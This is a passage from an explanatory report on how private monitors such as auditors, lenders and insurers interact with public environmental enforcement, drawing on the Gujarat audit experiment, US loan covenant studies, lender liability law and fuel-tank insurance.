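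It is harder to tell which part of the reform mattered most, because the plants in the treatment group got all of it. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor whom nobody checks could keep a higher fee and still invent the readings, or hand part of the fee back to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the backchecks. And a randomly assigned auditor would still have reason to skip the measurements if the fee did not cover them.

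The extra money probably did little by itself. The researchers estimate that doing the audit properly added about 26,000 rupees to the cost, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. Pay for accuracy seems to have helped, though. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at treatment plants when this pay began, but not at control plants. But everyone in the treatment group moved to the new pay at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have caused the jump.

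### Which plants cut their pollution

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, whether or not the plants had submitted audits. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group. Most of the difference came from water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower, although that estimate was only just statistically significant. The estimated fall in air pollution was small and not statistically significant.

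The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Some plants were so far above the limit that they could cut their pollution and still exceed it. The limit for biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of how much oxygen the organic waste in water uses up, was 30 milligrams per litre. Among plants that did not send their waste water elsewhere for treatment, the average in the backchecks was 191 and the standard deviation was 203. A plant at that average could cut its reading by 0.21 standard deviations, or about 43 milligrams per litre, and still be at almost five times the limit.

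The dirtiest plants accounted for the whole reduction. The estimated effect is close to zero for the cleanest three-quarters of the distribution and exceeds half a standard deviation near the dirtiest end. The Board's penalties followed a similar pattern. When its inspectors found a plant at up to 1.5 times a limit, the Board threatened closure or cut off utilities in less than 10 per cent of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 per cent. An honest audit report was therefore a serious risk mainly for plants far above the limit.

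A few control plants with extremely high readings account for part of the average reduction in pollution. When the researchers cap the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimated reduction falls from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue against the cap because these plants had records of violations and their other readings were high too. The estimates for individual parts of the distribution are also imprecise, and none is statistically significant by itself. So the evidence that auditors became more honest is considerably stronger than the evidence about how much pollution fell.

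The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300, but these figures depend on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution. They also warn that the effect might weaken after two years if backcheckers began to collude with auditors.

### What more inspections achieved

The same economists ran a second experiment in Gujarat at the same time, on the Board's own inspections (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). They doubled the rate of inspection and required the Board to assign the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

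An earlier version of the paper (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014) helps to explain why. It reports that treatment plants were more than twice as likely as control plants to be inspected and cited. But the Board was no more likely to find extreme polluters, with emissions of five times the standard, and these plants bear most of the costs of regulation. The average inspection cost a plant in the treatment group about half as much as in the control group.

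When the Board chooses which plants to inspect, it focuses on those it expects to be the dirtiest. According to Duflo and colleagues, these plants may get ten discretionary inspections a year, while half of all plants get fewer than one. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections targeted by the Board reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. But the Board knows little about how much individual plants pollute, and the researchers conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

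Honest audits could supply some of that information, since they cover plants that inspectors rarely visit. The earlier point that private monitoring tends to substitute for public inspection relied on an example in which the regulator and the private monitor catch violations independently. If the regulator instead reads the audits first and sends its inspectors to the worst plants, better audits can make each inspection more useful, and audits and inspections may become complements.

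The researchers could have tested this, because they assigned the extra inspections separately among plants with reformed audits and plants with ordinary ones. Some plants therefore got both changes, some got one and some got neither. But the 2013 article does not report how the two changes worked together. Its emissions results only compare plants that had just the reformed audits with plants that had neither change.

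### What Gujarat shows about enforcement

Even a comparison of all four groups would not show whether auditors need a regulator with the power to punish. The Board could penalise plants in both groups of the audit experiment, so the experiment varied how honest the monitoring was but not whether the Board could punish. Testing whether honest audits work without penalties would require introducing them where the regulator could not punish anyone or never received the reports. Some plants might still clean up under those conditions, perhaps because the auditor recommended a cheap improvement. Because the experiment did not create those conditions, it neither supports nor refutes the necessity claim. It does not test the quantity claim either, since the law required the audits whatever the Board did with them.

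The evidence from Gujarat offers some indirect support for the effectiveness claim. In the deterrence example, the same monitor made a difference only when the fine was higher, and something similar may have happened in Gujarat. The reform made reports more honest in general, but pollution fell only at the plants that faced severe penalties.

This evidence is still weaker than an experiment that varied the penalties. Besides facing different penalties, the dirtiest plants have more pollution to cut, and the first cuts may be cheap. The link to the Board is also an inference. Duflo and colleagues write that the plants cut their emissions "presumably because they understood" that the regulator would receive more reliable reports, but do not show that the Board punished more treatment plants as a result of the audits.

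A later experiment in Surat did vary what the state charged for pollution. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2022), in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, studied factories with continuous meters on their chimneys. Randomly chosen factories had to hold a permit for every unit of particles they emitted, while the others remained under the ordinary limits. The factories that needed permits emitted 20 to 30 per cent less. Both groups had meters, so the difference presumably came from the public rule. This supports the idea that the same information changes more behaviour when the state attaches a better-designed penalty to it. However, the readings came from meters, not from auditors who might want to please a client, so the result is little evidence about auditors' honesty.

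Plants in the audit experiment's control group faced a regulator that did cut off their electricity, and their auditors still filed false reports. Strong enforcement against polluters is therefore not enough to keep auditors honest and, as in the models of collusion, it may even tempt them to lie. A draft of the study, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012), contains some evidence that it does. Auditors misreported most often for the pollutants most likely to lead to a sanction, and they continued to do so after the reform, although they misreported less overall. The finding does not appear in the published article and rests on a comparison of only a few pollutants, so it deserves less weight than the main results.

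In Gujarat, a public authority therefore both punished the plants and made them accept auditors they had not chosen. Its role in imposing the auditors is easy to overlook because the researchers did much of the work, but they needed the Board to notify the plants of the new rules. A plant with something to hide would have been unlikely to volunteer for a randomly chosen auditor.

### Who checks the auditors?

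McAllister calls the agency's role in private verification "auditing the auditors". The agency's rules would cover who may act as a verifier, how firms select one, and how verifiers do their work. Gujarat already had many such rules, including requirements that auditors hold degrees and certificates and visit three times a year. But plants could choose their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the readings. On this evidence, rules about qualifications do little unless somebody also controls the choice of auditor and repeats some of the auditor's work.

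Financial auditing has had the same problem for longer. McAllister writes that auditors who lacked independence from their clients contributed to the US savings and loan crisis and to the collapse of the energy company Enron in the early 2000s. In 2002 Congress passed a law giving a private non-profit corporation the power to decide who may audit public companies, investigate auditors and set fines. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also argued for compulsory rotation of auditors, but Congress did not include it, and companies still hire and pay their own auditors.

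Many international companies send auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories follow a code of conduct on matters such as working hours and safety. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when an auditor had visited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when the team was all male.

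The result about payment agrees with the Gujarat experiment, and the result about repeat visits supports rules that rotate auditors. But Short and colleagues did not have backchecks, so they could count only the violations that auditors reported, not the ones that auditors missed or concealed. An auditor might find fewer problems on a second visit partly because the factory had fixed some of them.

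The buyer in these audits wants to know about problems that could damage its reputation, can choose a strict auditor, and can stop ordering from a bad factory. In principle, it could do both jobs that the Board did in Gujarat. If strict audits for buyers made factories safer where the state did nothing, they would count against the necessity claim. But the study measured what auditors reported, not whether the factories improved.

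### The US rule on audits of chemical plants

The United States has gone back and forth for almost a decade over whether to require outside audits at plants that could have serious chemical accidents. EPA regulates these plants under the Clean Air Act's Risk Management Program. In January 2017, a week before Donald Trump first took office, EPA published amendments that required some plants to hire a third-party auditor instead of auditing themselves. Plants had until 2021 or 2022 to comply, according to *RMP Rulemaking Redux* by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. EPA rescinded the requirement in December 2019, before any plant had to comply.

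EPA brought the audits back in February 2024, under President Biden, in a rule called Safer Communities by Chemical Accident Prevention. The rule required them at facilities that had reported accidents, according to AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists. In March 2025, with Trump in office again, EPA announced it would reconsider the rule.

EPA published its new proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements*, on 24 February 2026. According to Beveridge & Diamond, EPA could either abolish the third-party audits or require them only at facilities with two or more reportable accidents within five years. Under the proposal, the agency in charge could no longer demand an audit in other cases, and any remaining audit requirement would expire after ten years.

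The 2024 rule is still being challenged in a federal appeals court, but the case is on hold while EPA works on the new one, according to DLA Piper's *EPA proposes rollback of prescriptive risk management program* (2026). The public comment period had closed by 7 August 2026, and the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in the year (*EPA proposes significant revisions to Risk Management Program regulations*, 2026).

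EPA argues that the older rules were already working. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, reports agency figures in which reportable accidents fell by 45 per cent, from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. This happened without compulsory outside audits, since the 2017 audit requirement never took effect and the 2024 rule came later. But there is no comparison group, so the figures can't be used to estimate how many of the remaining 81 accidents an audit might have prevented.

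The Gujarat results do not strongly support the 2024 rule either. The rule let plants hire and pay their own auditors, without random assignment or a programme of backchecks, so in these respects it resembled Gujarat's old scheme more than the reformed one. It did include a "cooling-off" period to keep some distance between auditors and plants. The 2026 proposal would remove this period even if EPA decided to keep some of the audits. In that case, plants with repeated accidents would still have to pay for an outside audit, but there would be less protection against auditors who want to please them.

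## Do lenders restrain polluters more where the state enforces the law?

Research on US loans supports both the claim that public enforcement increases private monitoring and the claim that it makes monitoring more effective. The evidence that penalties make banks pay more attention to pollution is stronger than the evidence that the same loan terms achieve more under a strict regulator. The Gujarat experiment could not test whether enforcement increases monitoring, because the law required audits whatever the regulator did with them. US banks mostly decide for themselves how closely to watch a borrower's pollution, so the amount of monitoring can rise or fall with enforcement.

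### What environmental covenants require

Choy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Public environmental enforcement and private lender monitoring*, examined loans to US companies for three types of environmental covenant:

- A disclosure covenant requires the borrower to tell the lender about important environmental matters, or to discuss them when the lender asks.
- An action covenant requires the borrower to prevent environmental damage or repair it.
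- An audit covenant requires the borrower to hire professionals to carry out an environmental audit.

The sample is 2,073 loan contracts with firms in heavy industry from 1996 to 2016. According to Jiang, a co-author, 42 per cent of the loans had at least one of these covenants. Among those loans, 51 per cent had only disclosure covenants, 8 per cent had only action covenants, and none had only audit covenants. Another 29 per cent combined disclosure with either action or audits, and 13 per cent, or about one in twenty of all loans in the sample, had all three types.

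Banks did not leave the other 58 per cent of borrowers free to pollute. Loan contracts typically require the borrower to comply with environmental law, as Dai, Landsman and Peng (2024) point out in *Spillover Effects of Environmental Enforcement Actions through Private Lending*. But a bank with only this promise may not find out when the borrower breaks it. Checking can require site inspections and technical knowledge of the borrower's production process, and Dai and colleagues expect banks to do little of it when they see no immediate risk from regulators.

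A borrower with an audit covenant hires its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old scheme. But here the bank has its own money at risk, so it has a reason to reject a report that looks false.

### More covenants where enforcement is stricter

Choy and colleagues measured enforcement intensity as the average number of inspections and enforcement actions per manufacturing facility in each state and year. Borrowers who faced more enforcement were more likely to have environmental covenants if they polluted heavily or if real property (land and buildings) secured the loan.

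Both conditions, and the stronger effect near bankruptcy, make sense if a bank is worried about repayment and collateral. A bank with land as security also risks having to pay for the clean-up itself if it gets too involved in running the site.

*Lenders' Environmental Monitoring*, a separate study that used machine learning to find environmental covenants in loan contracts, offers similar evidence. Lenders used these covenants more when they had more need to monitor, and this relationship was stronger for borrowers at high risk of financial distress or regulatory enforcement.

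These results support the quantity claim, although a covenant gives a bank the right to monitor without proving that it did. A bank could copy a disclosure covenant from an old contract and never question the borrower. Some researchers also find that lenders use covenants as a substitute for enforcement, so the relationship may depend on how researchers measure enforcement.

### Do covenants achieve more under a strict regulator?

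Choy and colleagues also matched the loans to the Toxics Release Inventory and found that, after borrowing, firms with environmental covenants cut their toxic releases more when they faced stricter enforcement.

This is a claim about a difference between differences, which an example with invented figures may make clearer.

| | Fall in releases without a covenant | Fall in releases with a covenant | Extra fall with a covenant (percentage points) |
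|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient state | 4% | 6% | 2 |
| Strict state | 10% | 20% | 10 |

In the example, enforcement reduces pollution even at firms without covenants, by 4 per cent in one state and 10 per cent in the other. Those reductions are not evidence about the effect of banks. The evidence for the effectiveness claim is the rise in the last column from 2 to 10. Jiang's summary of the study reports the direction of this effect but not its size, so it is unclear how much of the fall in pollution the combination of covenants and enforcement could explain.

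Several other findings suggest that the environmental covenants themselves matter. Borrowers with these covenants in strict states were more likely to modify their products to pollute less. Releases also fell more when a contract combined disclosure with action or audits. Choy and colleagues found no evidence that financial covenants, such as limits on further borrowing, had the same effect on pollution. If banks in strict states had simply lent to better-run companies, one might expect the same pattern for both kinds of covenant.

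Jiang suggests that regulators help banks by finding violations. A bank that reads about a violation can demand more information from the borrower, ask for an audit and insist on repairs. Information flows from the regulator to the private monitor, the reverse of the usual arrangement with auditors. Public inspections could therefore make private monitoring more useful instead of replacing it. However, the study's measure of enforcement combines inspections and sanctions, so it cannot show whether banks responded to the information or to the threat of penalties.

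*Solutions to pollution require lenders and regulators to work in tandem*, an article from the Rotman School of Management, where Choy took her doctorate, says that the effect of covenants is "greatly decreased in the absence of government regulation". This comes close to claiming that lenders need a regulator behind them, but the study compared US states with more and less enforcement, all of which were subject to federal environmental law. Its results could show that covenants do less in lenient states, but not what they would do in a country with no enforcement.

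### What selection could still explain

The study's first result makes its second harder to interpret, because banks did not assign covenants at random. If strict enforcement leads banks to put covenants on heavy polluters, then borrowers with covenants in strict states differ from those in lenient states. As with the dirtiest plants in Gujarat, heavy polluters might have reduced their releases more than other firms even without a covenant.

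Borrowers' own plans could have a similar effect. A company that already intends to install new equipment gives up little by accepting an action covenant. If more companies in strict states have such plans, covenants there will appear to work better.

The study also does not hold the amount of monitoring fixed. Two contracts may contain the same disclosure covenant, but the bank in the strict state may telephone the borrower every month while the bank in the lenient state never calls. Monitoring could therefore look more effective in strict states because banks there do more of it than their contracts show.

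Finally, the companies report their own releases. A firm that faces both a strict regulator and a cautious bank has more reason than most to report a low figure, though a strict regulator is also more likely to catch a false one. The increase in product modifications makes it less likely that false reports explain the whole result, but companies report the modifications themselves too.

States differ in their enforcement for many reasons, such as their industries and their voters' opinions, that may also affect how much companies pollute. Choy and colleagues used close elections to deal with part of this problem. When a candidate wins a seat in Congress by a very small margin, which party wins is partly luck, so states where a Democrat narrowly won should otherwise be similar to states where a Democrat narrowly lost. According to the Rotman School of Management, environmental covenants were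 associated with larger cuts in pollution where a Democrat had recently won a close race, and Choy says that enforcement also increased there.

This makes it less likely that some lasting difference between strict and lenient states explains the result. But banks still decided who got a covenant, so the choice of borrowers was not random. It is also unclear how the election affected the companies. A presentation by Bisetti reports that plants emit significantly less in districts where a Democrat narrowly won, with no difference in production and more investment in abatement. Stricter enforcement may be part of the reason, but companies might also expect new laws or more criticism from their representative. If heavy polluters react most strongly to any of these, and banks have put covenants on them, covenants will seem to matter more after a Democratic win even if the banks do nothing.

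Bisetti also reports that companies shift emissions between their plants according to the party of the local representative. A fall in pollution at one plant may therefore be partly offset by a rise at another. Choy and colleagues measured pollution for the whole company, which should reduce this problem.

### When another client of the bank pays the penalty

Dai and colleagues studied US public companies from 1987 to 2020 to see whether they polluted less after EPA penalised another borrower of the same bank. For example, EPA might penalise a chemical company in Ohio whose bank also lends to a paper mill in Oregon. Regulators treat the mill exactly as before, but its bank has just seen how much a pollution case can cost. If the mill then pollutes less, pressure from the bank is a plausible explanation.

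They began with enforcement cases from 1992 to 2016 that cost the company at least $100,000, in 2020 dollars, in penalties, compliance work or clean-up. For each case they identified the bank that had arranged the company's loan, known as the lead arranger. Several banks often share a large loan, and the lead arranger usually does most of the monitoring for the others, which makes it a delegated monitor in much the same sense as Diamond's bank.

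The treated firms were the same bank's other borrowers, and the control firms borrowed from banks that had no penalised client that year. Dai and colleagues excluded companies that the EPA had penalised, and compared the two groups from five years before the enforcement cases to five years after.

This design is called a stacked difference-in-differences. It treats each year's enforcement cases as a separate experiment, measures how much more the treated firms changed than the control firms, and then combines the experiments. A simpler method that pooled all the years would sometimes have compared newly treated firms with firms that an earlier case had already affected, which can bias the estimate. The stacked sample has 33,924 observations, each covering one firm in one year.

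Treated firms cut their toxic releases by about 25 per cent relative to the control firms. The estimated change in the logarithm of releases is −0.291, and

1 − *e*^(−0.291) ≈ 0.25

For a firm at the sample mean of 13,399 pounds a year, that is a reduction of almost 3,400 pounds. The two groups had followed similar trends before the enforcement cases, and the estimate changes little with controls for company size, debt and profits.

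Releases fell more where the bank had more reason to worry or more influence over the borrower. The table converts the paper's estimates into percentages in the same way.

| What differed between the treated firms | Fall in releases where it was low or absent | Fall in releases where it was high or present |
|---|---|---|
| Penalised clients' share of the bank's lending | 22% | 34% |
| Cost of the cases relative to the loans to those clients | 12% | 33% |
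| An earlier loan from the same bank | 18% | 39% |
| Share of the borrower's long-term debt owed to the bank | 21% | 35% |

The first difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, while the other three meet it.

A bank's most obvious threat is to stop lending. Dai and colleagues counted a relationship as ended if the same lead arranger did not refinance the loan within a year of its maturity. Banks with a penalised client were more likely to end relationships with other borrowers whose pollution rose, or fell less. At banks without a penalised client, changes in a borrower's pollution were not detectably related to refinancing.

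That contrast matters for the necessity claim because it suggests that banks began to punish polluters only after a regulator had made one of their clients pay. But the comparison banks still operated under US environmental law and may have monitored their borrowers in other ways. The estimate for the exposed banks alone is barely statistically significant. Some borrowers may also have chosen to leave, perhaps because another bank asked fewer questions.

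The companies seem to have spent money on the reductions. They adopted more abatement measures, including changes to their production processes, and released fewer types of toxic chemical. Their gross profit margins fell by 0.2 percentage points and their net margins by 0.3. They did not close plants or reduce production.

Other links between the companies could have produced the same pattern. A firm may clean up because EPA has just penalised a competitor or a neighbour. Dai and colleagues therefore left out plants in the same industry or state as a penalised plant, which made the estimated effect slightly larger. The effect also remained when they excluded companies that shared a large shareholder or a financial analyst with a penalised firm.

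Still, the effect is surprisingly large, given that penalised clients account for only 2.4 per cent of an exposed bank's lending on average. Dai and colleagues compare their estimate with one by Dasgupta, Huynh and Xia, who found that companies cut releases by 22 per cent after EPA took action against a nearby firm in their own industry. It would be odd if companies responded as strongly to a penalty against an unrelated client of the same bank. The average number of abatement measures also rose by only 0.035, compared with a sample average of 1.29. That is a small increase beside a 25 per cent fall in releases, although a single new process can remove a lot of pollution.

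Bank size is one possible explanation. Banks with more clients are more likely to have a penalised one, so the treated firms may tend to borrow from larger banks. The two groups of borrowers looked similar beforehand, but large banks could have tightened their environmental policies over these years for reasons unrelated to any penalty. The study also does not observe what the banks did between the enforcement case and the refinancing decision, so it infers the monitoring from the borrowers' behaviour.

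If the result is broadly right, it supports the quantity claim more directly than the research on covenants does, because the regulator turns its attention to one company and pollution falls at another. It also implies that comparing states may understate the influence of enforcement. A bank that loses money on a borrower in a strict state may also watch its borrowers in lenient states more closely, which would narrow the gap between strict and lenient states.

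However, banks' concern about pollution does not always reduce it. Ongena, Qui and colleagues (2026), in *Priced Only When It Hurts*, studied what happened when US banks became subject to annual stress tests, in which regulators check whether a bank has enough capital to survive a crisis. The banks began charging polluting borrowers about as much extra as if their credit ratings had dropped one or two notches, but emissions did not fall. A bank can protect itself by charging for a risk, and the borrower may find it cheaper to pay the higher rate than to clean up.

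### Why making the lender pay could increase accidents

*How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (Pitchford 1995) shows that making banks pay for the damage their borrowers cause can lead to more accidents. A legislature might consider such liability if fines on borrowers make banks more careful. The case for it seems strongest when the polluter is judgment-proof, because the bank has money that the polluter lacks.

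The argument assumes that the lender cannot write a contract specifying which precautions the borrower must take, that an accident bankrupts the borrower, and that competition keeps lenders' expected profits at zero, so they pass any increase in their costs on to borrowers through the interest rate.

In an invented example, a firm borrows 900 for a project that will bring in 2,000 if there is no accident. An accident would destroy the project and do 1,800 of damage to the neighbours. The probability of an accident is 20 per cent, but the owner can reduce it to 10 per cent by taking precautions that cost the owner 85.

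If the bank is not liable and expects the owner to take precautions, it must ask for 1,000 back, because it will be repaid only nine times in ten. The owner then keeps 1,000 if there is no accident and nothing otherwise. Precautions raise the chance of keeping that money by 10 percentage points, so they are worth 100 to the owner, who takes them.

Now suppose the bank is liable for all the damage. Even if it expects the owner to take precautions, it has to add the expected cost of an accident and ask for 1,200. This leaves the owner with 800 if all goes well. Precautions are then worth only 80 to the owner, less than they cost, so the owner won't take them. The bank foresees this and asks for 1,575.

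| Damage for which the bank is liable | Repayment the bank asks for | What the owner keeps if there is no accident | Value of precautions to the owner | Probability of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 900 | 1,100 | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| 1,800 | 1,575 | 425 | 42.5 | 20% |

Full liability compensates the neighbours but doubles the risk of an accident. It reduces the owner's profit from success without changing the owner's loss from failure, because a bankrupt owner loses everything either way.

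If the bank is liable for half the damage, the owner still takes precautions and the neighbours get 900 instead of nothing. Pitchford likewise concludes that partial liability is more efficient than either full liability or none. Requiring owners to put more of their own money into the firm can be equally efficient, although partial liability can get the victim more money from the lender. Boyer and Laffont (1995), in *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability*, compare Pitchford's model with their own and with one by Boyd and Ingberman. They report that all three support partial over full liability, though in different ways.

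Each of Pitchford's assumptions can be challenged. If some spills are too small to bankrupt the borrower, the lender can charge more after a small spill and less if there is none, which gives the borrower a reason to be careful. *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, by the economist Aymeric Bellon, attributes this argument to Lewis and Sappington (2001) and to Pitchford's later work. The argument holds only if the borrower cannot hide small spills and if precautions against small spills also prevent large ones. Such a contract would fail, for example, if a firm mopped up leaks promptly but neglected the valve on its largest tank.

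Competition among lenders also matters, because a lender with bargaining power earns more than it needs to stay in business and can give some of that profit back to the borrower as a reward for avoiding accidents. In a reply to comments on the original model, Pitchford (2001) accepts that a lender's bargaining power and wealth weaken the perverse effect.

The covenants that Choy and colleagues found are a more direct challenge. An action covenant requires the borrower to prevent or repair damage, and the first assumption is that lenders cannot effectively impose such requirements. Banks can also refuse to refinance a loan. Only evidence can settle whether these tools outweigh the effect of higher interest rates.

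### The US law that reduced lenders' liability

The Superfund law exempts a lender from paying for a clean-up if it holds rights over the site mainly to secure a loan and does not participate in management. Congress did not define participation, and courts disagreed about what it meant. Boyer and Laffont describe *United States v. Mirabile* (1985), in which the court treated one bank as an operator because it had supervised the business closely, but spared two less involved lenders.

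In 1990 a federal appeals court went much further, holding in *United States v. Fleet Factors* that a lender could be liable if it had the capacity to influence how the borrower handled hazardous waste, even if it never used that capacity. Banks had a lot to lose, since the average clean-up cost $25 million to $30 million in the mid-1990s. EPA issued a rule in 1992 to limit this liability, but another court struck it down because EPA had no authority to decide the matter.

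The decision gave banks a reason to monitor their borrowers, since a bank that might have to pay for a clean-up would want to know about leaking drums. But covenants and inspections were also evidence that the bank could influence the borrower, so monitoring might make it liable.

Congress settled the question of lender liability in September 1996 with a law that makes a lender liable only if it takes control of the borrower's environmental decisions or runs the site much as a manager would. The law also lists activities that do not make a lender liable, including writing environmental covenants, inspecting the site and requiring the borrower to deal with a leak. These limits on liability made monitoring legally safer for lenders but also removed much of their reason to do it.

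*Fresh Start or Fresh Water* measures the net effect. The *Fleet Factors* decision was binding only in the Eleventh Circuit (Alabama, Florida and Georgia), so the 1996 law reduced lenders' liability more there than elsewhere. The 2021 draft compares about 250 plants in those states with plants elsewhere in the country, about 3,400 plants in all, from 1992 to 1999.

After the law passed, releases of the kind covered by Superfund rose by about 13 per cent at the plants in the Eleventh Circuit, relative to the other plants. The Eleventh Circuit plants were also 2.5 percentage points more likely to violate hazardous waste rules in a given year, a substantial increase given that about 12 per cent of the observations in the sample include a violation. Production did not change. The findings contradict the prediction that lower liability would make borrowing cheaper and lead firms to invest more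 in preventing pollution.

The most persuasive evidence is that air pollution did not change. Superfund does not make anyone pay for chimney emissions, so the 1996 law gave banks no reason to care less about them. A general decline in environmental standards in the South would probably have affected both kinds of pollution. The increase was also larger at firms with more debt, at firms closer to bankruptcy, and for the toxic chemicals most likely to lead to a Superfund clean-up. A bank worried about liability would have watched these firms and chemicals most closely before 1996.

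The 2026 version of *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* confirms the direction of the main result. The earlier draft found that abatement through changes to the production process fell by 37 per cent, while the 2026 version reports the 14.7 per cent fall in investment in abatement technologies mentioned above. These may be different measures, but the direction of the effect seems more certain than its size.

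The later version also finds that lenders with more liability offered loans on less favourable terms, so Pitchford appears to be right that liability makes borrowing more expensive. But firms with more expensive loans polluted less. Bellon suggests that banks used the price of credit to reward cleaner borrowers, and perhaps used shorter loans to check on borrowers more often. In Pitchford's model, the bank cannot see a borrower's precautions, so it charges careful and careless borrowers the same rate. If a bank can tell them apart and charge them different rates, higher liability gives borrowers a reason to be careful.

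All the plants that the 1996 law affected most were in a single circuit, so another change there at about the same time could still explain some of the result. Bellon checked twelve measures of state taxes, economic conditions and public finances and found no unusual change in any of them. The 2021 draft also lacks detailed data on firms' loans, so Bellon infers what the banks did mainly from which firms and chemicals changed.

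After 1996, EPA could still make polluters clean up, but the banks' share of the risk had changed. The banks' monitoring therefore seems to have depended on their own potential liability as well as their borrowers'. This does not settle whether full liability would work, because *Fleet Factors* may not have imposed it in practice. Liability was legally unlimited, but EPA could afford to clean up only the worst sites, and a bank could reasonably expect not to pay for many of the others. The plants in the Eleventh Circuit may thus have operated under something closer to the partial liability that Pitchford recommended.

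## What makes an insurer reduce pollution rather than only pay for it?

An insurer that covers pollution must pay for the damage, so it has a more direct reason to prevent pollution than a bank, which loses money only if the borrower cannot repay the loan. But an insured firm no longer bears the full cost of its own accidents and may take less care, which economists call moral hazard. Insurance reduces pollution only if the insurer's influence on the firm outweighs this effect.

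### How insurers influence their clients

Liability insurers use a variety of tools against moral hazard, as Baker and Swedloff explain in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*. Underground fuel tanks at petrol stations illustrate several of them. Most leaks start when a tank or pipe corrodes, so old steel tanks are the most dangerous. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, give the yearly premiums that one large insurer charged per tank in 2004:

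| Age of tank | Single-walled | Double-walled |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 years | $284–339 | $185–221 |
| 16–20 years | $760–1,030 | $365–426 |
| 26–30 years | $1,450–1,690 | $441–509 |
| Over 35 years | $1,850 | $620 |

A double-walled tank cost about $2,600 to $3,000 more than a basic one but saved more than $5,300 in premiums over thirty years, in present value. An owner who needed a new tank therefore had a reason to buy the safer kind. The insurer also raised the premium by 10 to 20 per cent after a leak.

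An insurer can also refuse to provide cover. In 1997, one of three insurers would not cover a typical bare steel system from 1975. The other two would have charged $3,800 and $5,610 a year, compared with $825 and $1,320 for a new fibreglass system. Conditions of cover also give the insurer information. Owners had to declare past leaks when they renewed, and the insurer could cancel their cover if they had hidden one. Some insurers rewarded owners for using particular maintenance companies, and inspections by an insurer's own surveyor serve a similar purpose.

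An exclusion instead returns the risk to the client. A firm that can pay for the damage then has the same reason to be careful as it would without insurance. If a firm cannot pay, the exclusion protects the insurer but leaves the neighbours with the loss.

### When does insurance make a firm more careful?

Whether an insurer reduces pollution depends largely on who would pay for the damage without insurance. Suppose a petrol station has a 10 per cent chance of a leak that would do 1,000 of damage, for which the owner is liable. A better tank costs 60 and lowers the chance to 2 per cent. It is worth buying because it prevents 80 of expected damage. If a risk-based premium equals the expected damage, the tank lowers the premium from 100 to 20.

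| What the owner can pay | Insurance | What the owner saves with a better tank | Does the owner buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | 80 | Yes |
| 1,000 | Same premium for everyone | 0 | No |
| 1,000 | Premium based on risk | 80 | Yes |
| 300 | None | 24 | No |
| 300 | Same premium for everyone | 0 | No |
| 300 | Premium based on risk | 80 | Yes |

If the owner can pay for the whole leak, insurance can at best restore the incentive it took away, but risk-based insurance gives an owner with only 300 a new incentive.

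The poorer owner would not choose to buy this insurance, because going without it means an expected loss of 30 (a tenth of 300), while the cheapest way to be insured costs 80 (60 for the tank and 20 for the premium). Insurance thus does the most good for the firms with the least reason to buy it, which is a strong argument for making it compulsory. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, also includes judgment-proofness among the conditions that determine whether insurance has a "net regulatory effect" or a "net hazard effect".

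The example also assumes that the insurer knows which tank the owner has. If it doesn't, it has to charge safe and dangerous stations the same premium, so owners don't save on insurance by buying a better tank.

### Can insurers regulate better than the state?

Ben-Shahar and Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that private insurers can do the work of regulators in some areas. Setting standards, deciding who may do something dangerous, checking the results and working out the penalties all take information, and they think insurers are better equipped than government to collect and use it. In a shorter version published by the Cato Institute, they add that government regulators do not earn more for performing well.

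In the areas Ben-Shahar and Logue describe, the law still determines whether somebody is liable but does little else, leaving the rest of the regulation to insurers. Liability is crucial for pollution because an insurer has no reason to inspect a tank if the owner would not have to pay for a leak.

Other legal scholars reply that this expects too much of insurers, who rarely reduce risk below what it would be without insurance. They argue that much of what insurers do to prevent carelessness only offsets the carelessness that insurance encourages. For example, a driver who becomes reckless after buying a policy, then careful again because an accident would raise the premium, is no safer than before buying it.

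Insurers may lack the incentive to do more to reduce pollution. If an insurer pays for research into safer tanks, its competitors can use the results for free. An insurer can often cut its costs more cheaply by excluding a hazard or disputing a claim than by preventing leaks. Insurers may also lack the data. According to EPA figures that Yin and colleagues cite, underground tanks in the United States had about 6,300 new leaks a year, enough for an insurer to learn which kinds of tank are dangerous. An insurer of a new technology, or of accidents that happen once in a generation, has much less data.

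Two studies compare private insurance with different alternatives, and that difference matters in settling the disagreement. A study of petrol stations in Michigan compares it with a public fund that covered everyone for the same fee. A study of oil and gas producers in Texas comes closer to comparing it with no cover at all.

### Petrol stations in Michigan

In 1988 EPA required owners of underground fuel tanks to prove they could pay for a leak. They generally had to buy at least $1 million of insurance per leak or join a state fund with similar cover. Many stations are small businesses, and a bad leak can cost more than the station will ever earn. Retailers protested that private insurance was scarce and expensive, so many states, including Michigan, Illinois and Indiana, set up funds. Fuel taxes provided most of the money, and owners typically paid $100 a year per tank, however old or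 rusty it was.

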